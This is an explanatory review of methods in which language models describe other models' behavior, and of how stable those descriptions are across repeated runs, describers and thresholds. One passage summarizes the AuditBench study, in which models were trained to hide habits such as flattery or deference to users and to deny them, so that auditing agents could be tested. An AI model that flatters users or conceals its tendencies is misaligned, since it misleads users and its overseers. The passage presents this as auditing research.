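# How stable are behavioral descriptions of language models written by other language models?

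## How are descriptions of a model's behavior produced, and what would make one stable?

A behavioral description of a language model is a plain-language statement about how the model tends to act, such as that it hedges, often uses headings, declines medical questions, or jokes. Users have always formed such impressions by reading a model's responses themselves. In recent years, researchers have used other language models for much of this reading, which can go through far more transcripts than a person would and write down the traits they find. Part of the appeal is that a description can, in principle, reveal a habit that nobody was looking for, while a fixed test measures only what its designers thought to measure.

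Suppose a developer has two chat models, A and B, and a few hundred questions that real users typed. Both models answer every question. The developer gives a third model a sample of the paired answers and asks how the two sides differ. It replies, "A is friendlier, B is more formal." *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) introduces its system with this contrast, putting Meta's Llama 3 on the friendly side and GPT-4 and Claude on the formal one. Staff at Arena, which runs a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers, had already concluded from the votes that Llama 3's outputs were friendlier and more conversational than those of its rivals.

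A and B are the target models, and the third model is the describer. The request it receives is the describer prompt, and the users' questions form the prompt bank. A description usually breaks down into hypotheses, which are single checkable statements such as "A gives longer answers than B". Another language model, the verifier (also called a judge or discriminator in papers), checks each hypothesis against the target models' outputs. The best check uses held-out outputs, which are answers the describer was not given.

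A description is stable to the degree that repeating the analysis, or altering it slightly, yields the same claims. A developer who is told "A is friendlier" might be told "A uses more bullet points" instead after rerunning the same analysis, using another describer, or drawing a different sample of questions. How far the developer can rely on the first claim depends partly on whether these further analyses would repeat it.

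### From prompts to hypotheses

Most systems follow the same steps in the same order, though the details differ. The prompt bank comes first and limits what the descriptions can cover. If no prompt touches on medicine, no description will mention how the models handle medical questions. Both target models then answer the prompts. They normally generate text partly at random, so running the same prompt again would produce somewhat different answers. The describer rarely gets all the answers at once, and instead proposes hypotheses from a handful or a few dozen at a time. Researchers usually run it many times on different subsets, so the proposals overlap, and another step has to merge ones like "more casual" and "less formal". Last, the verifier checks the hypotheses against a larger or fresh set of answers, and the researchers discard any it fails to confirm.

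This propose-then-check design comes from work on text collections in general. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) looked for a sentence that is more often true of one collection than of another, such as "is military-related". Their describer, GPT-3, could fit only five samples from each collection in its input. Five random texts can easily mislead, so the team trained a small classifier to pick out texts typical of each collection, drew many different sets of five, and gathered 60 candidate hypotheses. A second model then tested each candidate on 400 random pairs, one text from each collection, judging whether the first text fitted the hypothesis better than the second. The five candidates that did best became the description.

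Much of the descriptions' quality came from the check, because raw proposals from a describer of that generation were mostly noise. The team tested the system on 54 datasets that people had already described, and counted how often one of its five outputs came close to a human description. The smaller GPT-3 model alone succeeded on 4 datasets, or 7%. Adding only the trained verifier raised the count to 17, or 31%. Also training the smaller model to propose hypotheses raised it to 33, or 61%, and the largest version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, reached 76%.

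A year later, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added two things that later systems kept in some form. First, the system sees only half of each collection, and evaluators test its claims on the other half. Second, the describer prompt includes the user's goal, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". Raters judged 79% of the hypotheses directly relevant to what the user wanted to know when the prompt included a goal, and 52% when it did not. The paper defines the validity of a hypothesis as the share of texts in collection A that satisfy it minus the share in collection B. Human raters supplied the real values and a verifier approximated them, with a rank correlation of 71% between the two, which the paper calls informative yet unreliable. Some of the paper's 675 test problems compare the outputs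 of two language models, which is the developer's question about A and B.

### Three systems for comparing language models

VibeCheck is a tool that applies the idea to pairs of chat models. A "vibe" is an axis, such as formal to friendly. In each round, the describer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives 20 prompts with both models' answers, in batches of five, and is asked for axes that a person could easily interpret. It usually returns five to ten at a time. Dunlap and colleagues group the axes by meaning and have GPT-4o remove near-duplicates, which leaves about ten to check.

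Two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then score each pair of answers on each axis. The score is 1 if model A is higher on the axis, −1 if model B is, and 0 if they are level or the axis doesn't apply. Language models often favor whichever answer comes first, so each verifier scores every pair in both orders, and a verdict that flips with the order counts as 0. The system averages the two verifiers' scores and rounds the result. It drops an axis if the verifiers agree too little, meaning that their Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) is below 0.2. It also drops an axis if its average score over all pairs, called its separability, is below 0.05, because such an axis hardly distinguishes the models.

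A simple statistical model then predicts, from the surviving axes, which target model wrote which answer. The pairs it gets wrong go back to the describer, which is instructed to find differences not yet on the list. The default is three rounds, but the team ran only one for math problems and image captions. They also used 40 samples a round to compare human answers with ChatGPT's, and cut the batches to two for news summaries.

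The description depends partly on chance because the describer reads only a small sample of the answers. The main comparison of Llama 3 with its rivals had 839 paired answers for discovery. In three rounds of 20, the describer read at most 60 of them, or about 7%. The verifiers examine far more answers, but they can only score axes that the describer proposed. And because each round starts from the errors of the one before, an unusual first batch can influence the later ones.

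Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a similar pipeline that removes this bottleneck. ("Model diffing" means automatically finding behavioral differences between models.) They take 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and collect one answer per prompt from each of the two target models. The describer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads all 1,000 pairs of answers one at a time and lists the differences it finds in each. The team then replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster when an algorithm groups the remarks by meaning. Gemini makes general claims only after this step, when it sums up each cluster in one testable hypothesis.

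The direction comes from a vote. If a cluster holds 40 remarks about brevity and 30 of them name A as the briefer model, the hypothesis becomes "A gives shorter answers". Where the leading model accounts for less than 65% of the remarks, the cluster goes in the bin. Gemini 2.5 Flash also acts as the verifier, first on the 1,000 discovery prompts, to weed out hypotheses that the data behind them do not support, and then on 500 held-out prompts. It does not know which model a hypothesis is supposed to favor, and the order of the two answers is random. (The same paper runs a rival method alongside, which looks for differences in the internal features that the answers activate in another language model.)

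Unlike VibeCheck, this method doesn't depend on which pairs the describer happens to read, at least once the prompt bank is fixed. But its results do depend on how finely the clustering algorithm divides the remarks, which determines whether "shorter" and "less detailed" become one hypothesis or two. A cluster near the 65% threshold may also be kept in one run and dropped in the next.

The third system is meant for someone who has changed a model and wants to know what else changed with it. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a base model with a retrained or edited version. They first group the prompts by topic, which keeps the describer, GPT-5, from mistaking a difference between topics for a difference between models. One of their prompt banks comes with 135 categories, and they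 cluster the prompts in two others into 50 and 15 groups. For each group, GPT-5 sees 20 outputs from each model and writes a single hypothesis of at most 100 words. They instruct it to focus more on content and meaning than on style or formatting.

For each hypothesis, the verifier, an open model called Qwen3-Next, receives one held-out prompt and answer at a time, with no label showing which model wrote the answer. It returns a score from 0 to 100 for how well the text fits the hypothesis's description of the base model rather than the altered one. All answers to the same prompt stay on the same side of the split, so no prompt is used both to find hypotheses and to test them. The team collects between 80 and 400 scores per hypothesis, depending on the experiment, and summarizes them as an AUC, the chance that a text from one model scores above a text from the other, where 0.5 is guessing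 and 1 is perfect. A statistical test then limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those reported.

In the last step, GPT-5 condenses the surviving hypotheses into a list of recurring themes, which a reader will probably look at first. Pope and colleagues do not test these themes but name doing so as future work. An optional feature also affects stability. As hypotheses accumulate, GPT-5 summarizes what they already cover, and the describer prompt for the next group then includes a request to look for something else. This widens coverage but makes each hypothesis depend on earlier ones, so the same 20 outputs could yield one statement early in a run and another late.

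The describers in these systems are models from 2024 and 2025, but the method is widely used. StringSight, a tool from VibeCheck's lead author, extracts behavioral traits from model responses, clusters them and measures how much they matter. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Shanker and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) applies the idea to long records of AI agents at work to find recurring failures. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* describes a single target model instead of comparing two. Each transcript is split into the user's turns, the model's reasoning and its replies, and a language model then lists 10 to 20 notable features of each piece.

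### Accuracy and frequency

Checking a hypothesis produces a pile of verdicts, and there is more than one way to boil them down. Kempf and colleagues keep two numbers apart. Take n held-out prompts with both models' answers. For a hypothesis h and the i-th prompt with its answers, written tᵢ, the verdict J(h, tᵢ) is 1 if the behavior is present and stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if the hypothesis does not apply or the answers are level. Then

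frequency(h) = (number of cases with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of cases with J = 1) / (number of cases with J ≠ 0)

Frequency is how often the hypothesis applies at all. Accuracy is how often it points to the right model when it does.

Suppose that, across 500 held-out prompts, "A uses more tables" applies in 50 cases and is right in all of them, so its frequency is 0.10 and its accuracy is 1.00. "A is warmer" applies in all 500 and is right in 275, so its frequency is 1.00 and its accuracy is 0.55. The first describes a rare habit that identifies A whenever it appears, while the second describes a slight tendency across all the prompts. Some earlier work combines frequency and accuracy into one score by subtracting wrong cases from right ones and dividing by the total number of prompts. That score is 50/500 for tables and (275 − 225)/500 for warmth, which is 0.1 in both cases. In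 general, it equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

VibeCheck's separability is this kind of combined score, so its threshold of 0.05 is easier to pass than it may look. An axis passes if it applies to every pair and points to the same model in 52.5% of them, or if it applies to only one pair in twenty but points to the same model every time. The 2023 definition of validity is also a combined score, so a trait present in 10% of one collection and none of the other scores the same as a trait present in 55% of one and 45% of the other.

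Weak tendencies are the main concern for stability. If a hypothesis has an accuracy of 0.55, a new sample of prompts or a slightly different verifier could reverse its direction or push it below a threshold. A hypothesis like the one about tables would probably keep its direction better, but it has a frequency of only 10%. A describer that reads 20 pairs will see about two in which a table distinguishes the responses, and may not mention them.

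### What can vary, and what stability leaves open

Five things can change between analyses. The describer can be a different model. Its prompt can change, for example by asking for content and not style, supplying a goal, or capping the answer at 100 words. The conversations can come from a new prompt bank or from another draw from the old one. Randomness in text generation can change both the target models' answers and the describer's account of them. Finally, a different verifier can change which proposed descriptions survive, though not the proposals themselves. A description may hold up well under one of these changes and badly under another, so calling it "stable" means little unless we specify what varied.

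Research on language models that write code for data analysis gives some idea of how much chance and the choice of model can affect results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tests six models at four randomness settings with two styles of prompting. The models' analyses diverged at particular steps, much as human analysts given the same data differ in how they prepare and clean it. The paper recommends running any such analysis with models from at least two providers. The size of the effect may not carry over to behavioral descriptions, because code for a statistical estimate is very different from a list of character traits. The paper also notes that a result is not wrong merely because it differs from a human analyst's, which applies to behavioral descriptions too.

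A description is stable if another analysis would return the same claims, and true if those claims hold of the target models. It can be either without the other. Suppose A writes longer answers than B, uses more tables and jokes more. A describer with room for one sentence might report the length in one run, the tables in the next and the jokes in a third. These descriptions would be unstable even though all of them are true. Zhong and colleagues noted in 2022 that one short sentence often cannot capture all the ways in which two collections of text differ, so several descriptions can be plausible at once. For example, researchers had long used one dataset to test whether systems could tell subjective from objective sentences. Zhong and colleagues' system described the two halves as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films. When the team reread the dataset's original paper, they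 found that the sentences did come from those sources.

The opposite case, a description that is stable but false, is more worrying because it looks like success. If a describer treats length as thoroughness and model A merely rambles, the describer will output "A is more thorough" on every run and with every sample. A verifier that makes the same error will then confirm the claim on held-out outputs. The pipeline of Kempf and colleagues, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, has no built-in guard against such a shared error, though the team confirmed some findings by direct counts. VibeCheck has a partial guard, since one of its two verifiers comes from a different company than the describer. Pope and colleagues count a hypothesis as validated if it lets the verifier tell the models apart under the prompts used, and they warn that parts of it may not accurately explain why the models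 differ.

Instability matters even when every claim in a description is true, because readers take a short description as a ranking. A developer who reads that model A is friendlier and model B more formal will assume that these are the main differences, or at least that nothing more important is missing. If a second run would have told her, just as truthfully, that A gives riskier financial advice, then the first description misled her by omission. Accuracy and frequency cannot reveal this, because they measure only the hypotheses on the list. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot detect true differences that go unreported. A reliable description must therefore make claims that are true of the model and that an equally good analysis would find again.

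None of the three designs guarantees the second condition. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that running VibeCheck several times can produce different vibes and different results, which makes findings hard to reproduce exactly, but they give no figure for this variation.

Any measure of stability needs a rule for when two descriptions are the same. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare many outputs of a model, found that its participants had no shared way to say what "similar" means for text. One participant asked for stories about a boy and his pet, got varied plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether that counted as similar. The same problem arises when comparing behavioral descriptions, and system designers often settle it in a prompt without drawing much attention to it. VibeCheck's instructions for merging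 treat "emotional tone" and "empathy" as one axis under two names. Its instructions for later rounds suggest "use of exclamation points" as a new axis when "enthusiasm" is already on the list. Under the second rule, a run that reports exclamation points where the previous run reported enthusiasm has found something new, though many readers would say it had found the same thing.

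## How much do descriptions differ when the same analysis is simply repeated?

If the developer tries a new describer and the main finding changes, the new describer may be responsible, but the old one might also have produced a different finding on a second run over the same saved answers. Until she knows how much identical runs differ, she can't attribute a change to the describer, a reworded describer prompt or a fresh sample of conversations.

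Psychologists make a similar distinction when they test questionnaires, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies it to language models. Test-retest reliability is consistency across runs with the same prompt and settings, while parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Researchers can reduce the randomness in text generation by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, but they still need repeat runs because rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced model updates can also change the output.

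Most of the variation between answers to differently worded prompts can also appear when the same prompt is repeated. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 answers to each of 30 prompts and their paraphrases from 42 models. Answers to a prompt and to its paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.781, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, which is already 0.179 short of 1, so rewording added only 0.04 to the shortfall. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which used 15 prompts about bird flu, the variation from repeating a prompt and the variation from rewording it were statistically indistinguishable for Gemini.

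Chance also affects analyses that end in a yes or no. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents repeatedly analyzed the same financial data. Differences between runs accounted for 26% of the variance in a single decision for the most consistent of three models and 46% for the least consistent.

### Matching statements by meaning

Descriptions are harder to compare across runs than yes-or-no decisions, because a description is a list of sentences and two runs will rarely word a finding the same way. The usual solution is an embedding model, which turns each statement into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 for paraphrases and lower for statements about different things. The researcher picks a threshold and treats any pair above it as a possible match.

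Each statement may have only one partner. Without this rule, a broad statement like "A has a more engaging style" could match remarks on humor, warmth and follow-up questions all at once, and two quite different descriptions would appear to agree. An algorithm therefore looks for the set of one-to-one pairs that gives the most matches, and breaks ties by total similarity. If the descriptions contain K₁ and K₂ statements and M pairs match, then

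theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Churn is 0 if every statement has a partner and 1 if none does. Suppose two runs on models A and B each produce five statements, and the best pairing looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| First run | Partner in the second run | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A gives longer answers | A's answers are lengthier | 0.91 |
| A uses more headings and lists | A formats its answers more heavily | 0.84 |
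| A adds more safety warnings | A refuses more risky requests | 0.79 |
| A is warmer | A shows more empathy | 0.77 |
| A asks more follow-up questions | A makes more jokes | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.82, two pairs match and churn is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.76, four pairs match and churn is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The descriptions are the same in both cases, but the describer looks unreliable at the first threshold and fairly dependable at the second.

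Most readers would probably accept the pairs on length, formatting and warmth and reject the one on warnings and refusals, which gives a churn of 0.4. No similarity threshold accepts only those three pairs, because the pair on warnings and refusals has a higher similarity than one of them. A threshold of 0.78 also gives 0.4, but only because it accepts the pair on warnings and refusals and misses that correct one.

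Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 56 studies that used language models to find themes in texts, and recommend one-to-one matching of this kind for comparing a model's themes with a person's. They caution that studies reporting the same metric often use different embedding models, so their numbers aren't comparable. They also point out that themes often have no single counterpart, since one person's broad theme may cover several of another's narrow ones.

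In descriptions that compare two models, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" contradict each other, but they differ by one letter and would probably get nearly the same embedding. Anyone who computes churn for such descriptions has to check the direction of each claim separately.

### Comparing verdicts instead of wording

One can also compare hypotheses by the scores a verifier assigns when applying them, regardless of their wording. Pope and colleagues do this to shorten long lists of hypotheses. Their verifier scores a shared set of outputs from both target models under every hypothesis, and the similarity of two hypotheses is the correlation between their scores across these outputs. They then group similar hypotheses and show the reader one from each of three to eight groups. They do this within a single run, but the same calculation would work for hypotheses from two different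 runs.

This helps when two accurate statements share few words. Kempf and colleagues used two methods to compare two versions of a Gemini model. With one, they found that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". With the other, they found that it produces more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. An embedding model might well not rate these statements as similar, but a verifier should give them similar verdicts on most prompts, because both apply when there is a table. Contradictory statements would also get opposite scores, which would solve the problem with direction.

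However, traits that occur together are hard to separate this way. If A's long answers are also the ones with headings, "longer" and "more headings" will get similar scores even though they are different claims. Any two true hypotheses will also correlate to some extent because A's outputs score higher than B's on both. Computing the correlation separately within each model's outputs would remove this effect. The verifier also has to stay the same throughout. When Pope and colleagues had two different verifiers score the same hypotheses, the average correlation between their scores ranged from about 0.37 to 0.63, depending on the models and prompts.

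### Vague statements agree too easily

Churn can be low simply because the descriptions are vague. Kempf and colleagues give "Model A produces better responses" as an example of a hypothesis too abstract to be useful. A describer that returned this sentence on every run would have a churn of 0, but it might return the same sentence for almost any two models.

One control is to compare the churn between runs on the same pair of models with the churn between runs on different pairs. If same-pair churn is 0.40 and different-pair churn is 0.90, the descriptions depend strongly on the models. If different-pair churn is only 0.45, most of the agreement between runs comes from phrases that the describer uses about any model.

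*Taxi* (2026), a study of AI agents that check possible security flaws in code, makes such a comparison by measuring the similarity between profiles of the agents' actions. Unrelated runs, with a different model and a different flaw, had a similarity of 0.23. One model working on two different flaws had a similarity of 0.29, which is only slightly higher and so gives little evidence of a recognizable personal style. Two different models working on the same flaw had a similarity of 0.58, so the task shaped the agents' behavior far more than the model did.

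Describers write hypotheses even when there is little difference to describe. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, their describer wrote 135 hypotheses per run, one for each topic, and none passed the verifier's test. If those rejected hypotheses had been similar from run to run, the agreement would have reflected the describer's tendencies rather than the models.

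### Ten runs on the same customer feedback

The most direct measurement of churn comes from business software. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight models the same 100 customer-support records and asked three questions: the top five reasons customers give feedback, their top three pain points, and their most important feature requests. Each model answered each question ten times. They matched themes by name, using an OpenAI embedding model and a threshold of 0.82. They then computed churn for every pair of a model's valid answers to the same question (45 pairs if all ten were valid) and averaged over the three questions.

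| Model | Valid answers (of 30) | Theme churn | Rank instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 | 0.000 |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 | 0.192 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 | 0.073 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 | 0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 | 0.067 |

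If two lists have five themes each, a churn of 0.616 means that they share about two themes on average, and a churn of 0.877 means that they share fewer than one. The models had received exactly the same records and the same question each time. (An agent that looked up themes in a fixed taxonomy did much better, and promoting that design is the main purpose of the paper.)

Rank instability, in the last column of the table, measures whether themes keep their order, from 0 for the same order to 1 for a complete reversal. It covers only themes that appear in both lists, and needs at least two of them, so a low score doesn't mean the lists are similar. Claude Fable 5 scores 0.000 even though its churn is 0.616. For example, if two lists of five share only "slow loading" and "billing errors", and both put slow loading first, their rank instability is 0 although three of the five themes have changed.

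In a second experiment, with 1,000 records, Fable's rank instability was 0.015, but Bagal and colleagues could compute it for only 72 of the 135 pairs of runs because the other 63 had fewer than two themes in common, including 24 with none. When a theme did appear in both runs, the number of records attached to it differed by only about 10% on average. So Fable was fairly consistent about the size and order of the themes that recurred, but much less consistent about which themes it reported. A describer with room for only a few differences must similarly choose which ones to report.

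Some of the measured churn may come from grouping or wording and not from a real change of subject. If one run reports "billing errors" and "refund delays" and the next combines them as "payment problems", at most one pair can match. Bagal and colleagues recalculated everything with looser and stricter thresholds, using the answers they already had from Fable:

| Records | Churn at 0.76 | Churn at 0.82 | Churn at 0.90 |
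|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.357 | 0.552 | 0.812 |
| 1,000 | 0.439 | 0.623 | 0.814 |
| 5,000 | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.889 |

At 100 records, the model repeated almost two thirds of its themes under the looser threshold and less than a fifth under the stricter one. No figure in this range is the true churn, so it would be a mistake to quote 0.552 as a property of the model. Comparisons that use the same threshold are safer.

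Churn seems to grow with the number of records, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Bagal and colleagues measured Fable on the same 100 records twice. They got 0.616 the first time, sending many requests at once, and 0.552 the second time, sending one at a time. That difference is nearly as large as the rise from 0.552 at 100 records to 0.623 at 1,000, and at the strictest threshold churn hardly rises. At 5,000 records, there were only three valid runs per question, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.197 to 1.000. The difference between the two Fable measurements also makes it hard to rank models with close scores, such as Fable, GLM and Opus, but it is too small to explain the gap between Fable and Gemini.

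Bagal and colleagues also tested a design that resembles many describer pipelines. They split 1,000 records into ten batches, had Claude Opus 4.8 analyze each batch separately, and then had it merge the ten results. Overall churn was 0.841, compared with 0.765 when Opus read everything at once, even though each call had less to read. Churn was slightly lower on reasons for feedback (0.689 against 0.756) but clearly higher on feature requests (0.931 against 0.820). Each answer depended on 11 calls to the model, and each call was another chance for runs to diverge. The pipeline of Kempf and colleagues also reads in small pieces, but it merges the results with a clustering algorithm and a vote, which may be steadier than a model's free-form summary.

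### A study that reports near-perfect agreement

An earlier study seems to show the opposite. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (Jain, Suh and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025), three models each analyzed the transcript of one interview with a therapist six times to find themes. Agreement between a model's runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.907 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Values above 0.80 are conventionally considered almost perfect agreement.

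The paper's list of recurring themes is less impressive. Jain and colleagues call a theme a consensus theme if it appears in at least half of the runs. No Gemini theme appeared in all six runs. Of its six consensus themes, two appeared in five runs, one in four, and three in three.

These counts allow a rough estimate of theme churn. Six runs make 15 pairs. A theme found in five runs is shared by 10 of those pairs, a theme found in four runs by 6, and a theme found in three runs by 3. Gemini's six themes give 35 matches in total, or 2.33 per pair. The average run contains 3.83 of the six themes, so churn is about 1 − 2.33/3.83 = 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for Claude. The true figures must be higher, because the list leaves out themes that appeared in only one or two runs.

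Much of the contrast between the two studies therefore comes from their measures. Jain and colleagues used a small embedding model and a loose threshold of 0.70. When Bagal and colleagues loosened their own threshold to 0.76, Fable's churn on 100 records was 0.357, about the same as Gemini's and GPT-4o's here. The results no longer look like opposites, although the two thresholds aren't on the same scale because the embedding models differ.

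The high kappa values are harder to explain. Kappa cannot exceed the share of cases in which two runs agree. If a theme appears in some but not all of the six runs, at most 10 of the 15 pairs of runs can agree on whether it is present. Every theme that Gemini reported was missing from at least one run, so a kappa based on these themes could not average more than 0.67. The reported 0.907 must come from some other way of matching themes, which the paper does not describe. The similarity scores are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average of 95.3% between Gemini's runs, but its chart of the individual pairs shows values mostly between 0.78 and 0.91. The counts of recurring themes are therefore better evidence. They also reverse the order of the models, since Claude has the lowest kappa but the most repeatable themes.

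Some of the remaining difference may be real, because a single interview offers fewer themes to choose from than 100 complaints from different customers, and the prompt told the models what to look for, including the therapist's methods and the clients' experiences. The type of question also matters. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times with a DeepSeek model. Answers to factual questions, such as the paper's publication details, had a similarity of up to 0.921 between runs, while the average over all questions was 0.664. Answers to questions that called for an assessment varied more, and asking how two language models differ is closer to that kind of question than to a factual one.

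### Repeated descriptions of models

Both studies measure how consistently a language model picks out themes from text, which is a large part of a describer's job. But the texts were customer complaints and a therapist's interview rather than model behavior, and neither task involved comparing two models or using a verifier to discard weak claims. Behavioral descriptions could be more or less stable than the themes in these studies.

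Pope and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They compared three pairs of models on three prompt banks and ran the whole pipeline three times, which gave 1,800 hypotheses. The average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.592, 0.589 and 0.594 in the three runs. Differences between runs explained 0.02% of the variance, and they call the method highly reproducible on this basis.

But this shows only that the hypotheses were about equally good on average, not that they were the same. The paper notes that "each run produces unique hypotheses", and the team did not match them across runs. The number that passed the verifier's test could also vary. For a model with ten edited facts, an average of 41 out of 135 hypotheses passed on the personality prompts, with a standard deviation of 12. The paper's lists of themes come from the first run only.

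In another experiment, which does concern content, they instructed a Gemini model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as a love of music or a belief in Hinduism. They then checked whether the pipeline would discover the trait by comparing the model with and without the instruction. They tested 36 traits, with four runs for each. The team counted only hypotheses from prompts about other subjects, and every run still produced at least one that named the trait. On average, 65% of the counted hypotheses named it, ranging from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

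The descriptions look more stable when one reads more of the output. Someone who reads all 35 or so hypotheses from a run will find the trait every time, but someone who picks one at random will miss it about a third of the time. Each run also drew new prompts, so the runs were not exact repeats, which if anything makes the perfect recovery rate more impressive. However, an instruction to play a character probably produces a far larger change in a model than the subtle side effects that such tools are meant to find.

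The results are less reassuring for subtler behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or deference to users, and not to admit it. In each of 16 runs per model, an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with the model and submitted ten guesses about its habit. With ordinary chat tools, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The agent identified a habit involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17 of 64.

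If every run had the same 17-in-64 chance of success, two runs on a deferential model would both name the habit about 7% of the time, and exactly one of them would name it about 39% of the time. The actual rates may differ, because the 64 runs cover four versions of the model, and the habit may be much easier to identify in some versions than in others. The agent also chose its own questions, so both the conversations and the conclusions varied between runs.

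Some claims that don't reappear when an analysis is repeated may be false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods in which language models search for behavior patterns without statistical safeguards, and found false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95. A verifier should remove many of these false claims, which might make the remaining ones vary less between runs, but two runs could still report different true claims.

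No published study appears to have measured how much the themes change between repeated descriptions of the same two models. Pope and colleagues released the validated hypotheses from all their runs, and each hypothesis belongs to a fixed topic, so the runs would be easy to compare topic by topic. Ten new runs of a 135-topic analysis would cost roughly $120 at the paper's average of about $0.09 per hypothesis.

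## Does the description change with the model that writes it?

The developer's pipeline uses at least two language models, including a describer and a verifier, and she can replace either one. A new describer may produce different hypotheses from the same saved answers, and a new verifier may keep a different subset of the existing hypotheses.

In some pipelines, it is hard to change the describer or the verifier without affecting the other, because the verifier's scores help determine what the describer works on next. This happens in VibeCheck's later rounds, and in Pope and colleagues' method when it steers the describer away from themes already covered.

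Each of the main pipelines uses a single model to write its descriptions. VibeCheck uses GPT-4o, Kempf and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Pope and colleagues use GPT-5. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write summaries of how well a model handles a topic such as high school physics. The study varied the format of these summaries, the number of drafting rounds and the model that later uses them, but not the model that writes them. The paper lists GPT-4o as the writer for one part of the study, in which volunteers rated summaries for clarity and relevance, but it does not compare GPT-4o's summaries with Claude's.

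No published experiment appears to have given several describers the same outputs from two language models and compared their descriptions. The available evidence comes from related tasks, a different kind of describer, and differences that one describer missed.

### Four describers on the same data

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) compared four describers given the same instructions, although its target models were small classifiers, not language models. In one dataset, for example, the classifiers predicted whether a blood donor would donate again. Each describer read a list of cases with the predictions of two classifiers, which were about equally accurate but disagreed on some cases, and explained where they differed. An evaluator, always Llama 3.3, then received the description and one classifier's predictions for new cases, and had to predict the other classifier's.

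The table shows the share of correct predictions for one type of classifier, logistic regression, in pairs that disagree on 20–25% of cases.

| Describer | Blood donors | Diabetes | Car ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The scores are close, given margins of 0.04 to 0.15. Llama was also the evaluator, but this gave it no visible advantage. Close scores are weak evidence that the descriptions agree, however. If two classifiers disagree on 20–25% of cases, an evaluator that copied the predictions it was shown without using the description would score 0.75 to 0.80.

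The cases where the classifiers disagree are more informative. Guessing at random would score 0.5 on these cases. On the blood donors, Llama's descriptions led to a score of 0.72, GPT-4o's to 0.70, Claude's to 0.67 and Gemini's to 0.64, which reverses their overall ranking. The margins of error are wide enough that the reversal may be chance, but it makes it hard to say which of the four models writes the best descriptions.

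The descriptions differ more than the scores. Doda and colleagues print excerpts for one pair of blood-donor classifiers. Claude and GPT-4o described overlapping groups of donors, with nearly the same ranges for three of the four inputs. According to Claude's description, the first classifier predicts a donation for these donors and the second does not, but according to GPT-4o's, the second is more likely to predict one. Where the two groups overlap, at most one description can be right. Gemini described a different group altogether.

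Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini all described the second of two car-rating classifiers as more lenient than the first. Claude and GPT-4o said it was more lenient toward cars with low maintenance costs, while Gemini said it was more lenient toward cars with high maintenance costs, and both descriptions could be true.

These excerpts contain one text per describer, so they can't show whether a second run of Claude would have contradicted the first. Bagal and colleagues found that themes changed substantially between repeated runs of every model they tested, so each describer needs repeat runs before a difference can be attributed to the change of model. Reversed comparisons are probably also more common with tables of numbers than with prose, where it is easy to see which of two answers is longer. In a pipeline that takes a vote over hundreds of remarks, as Kempf and colleagues' does, a single reversed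 remark usually wouldn't change the result.

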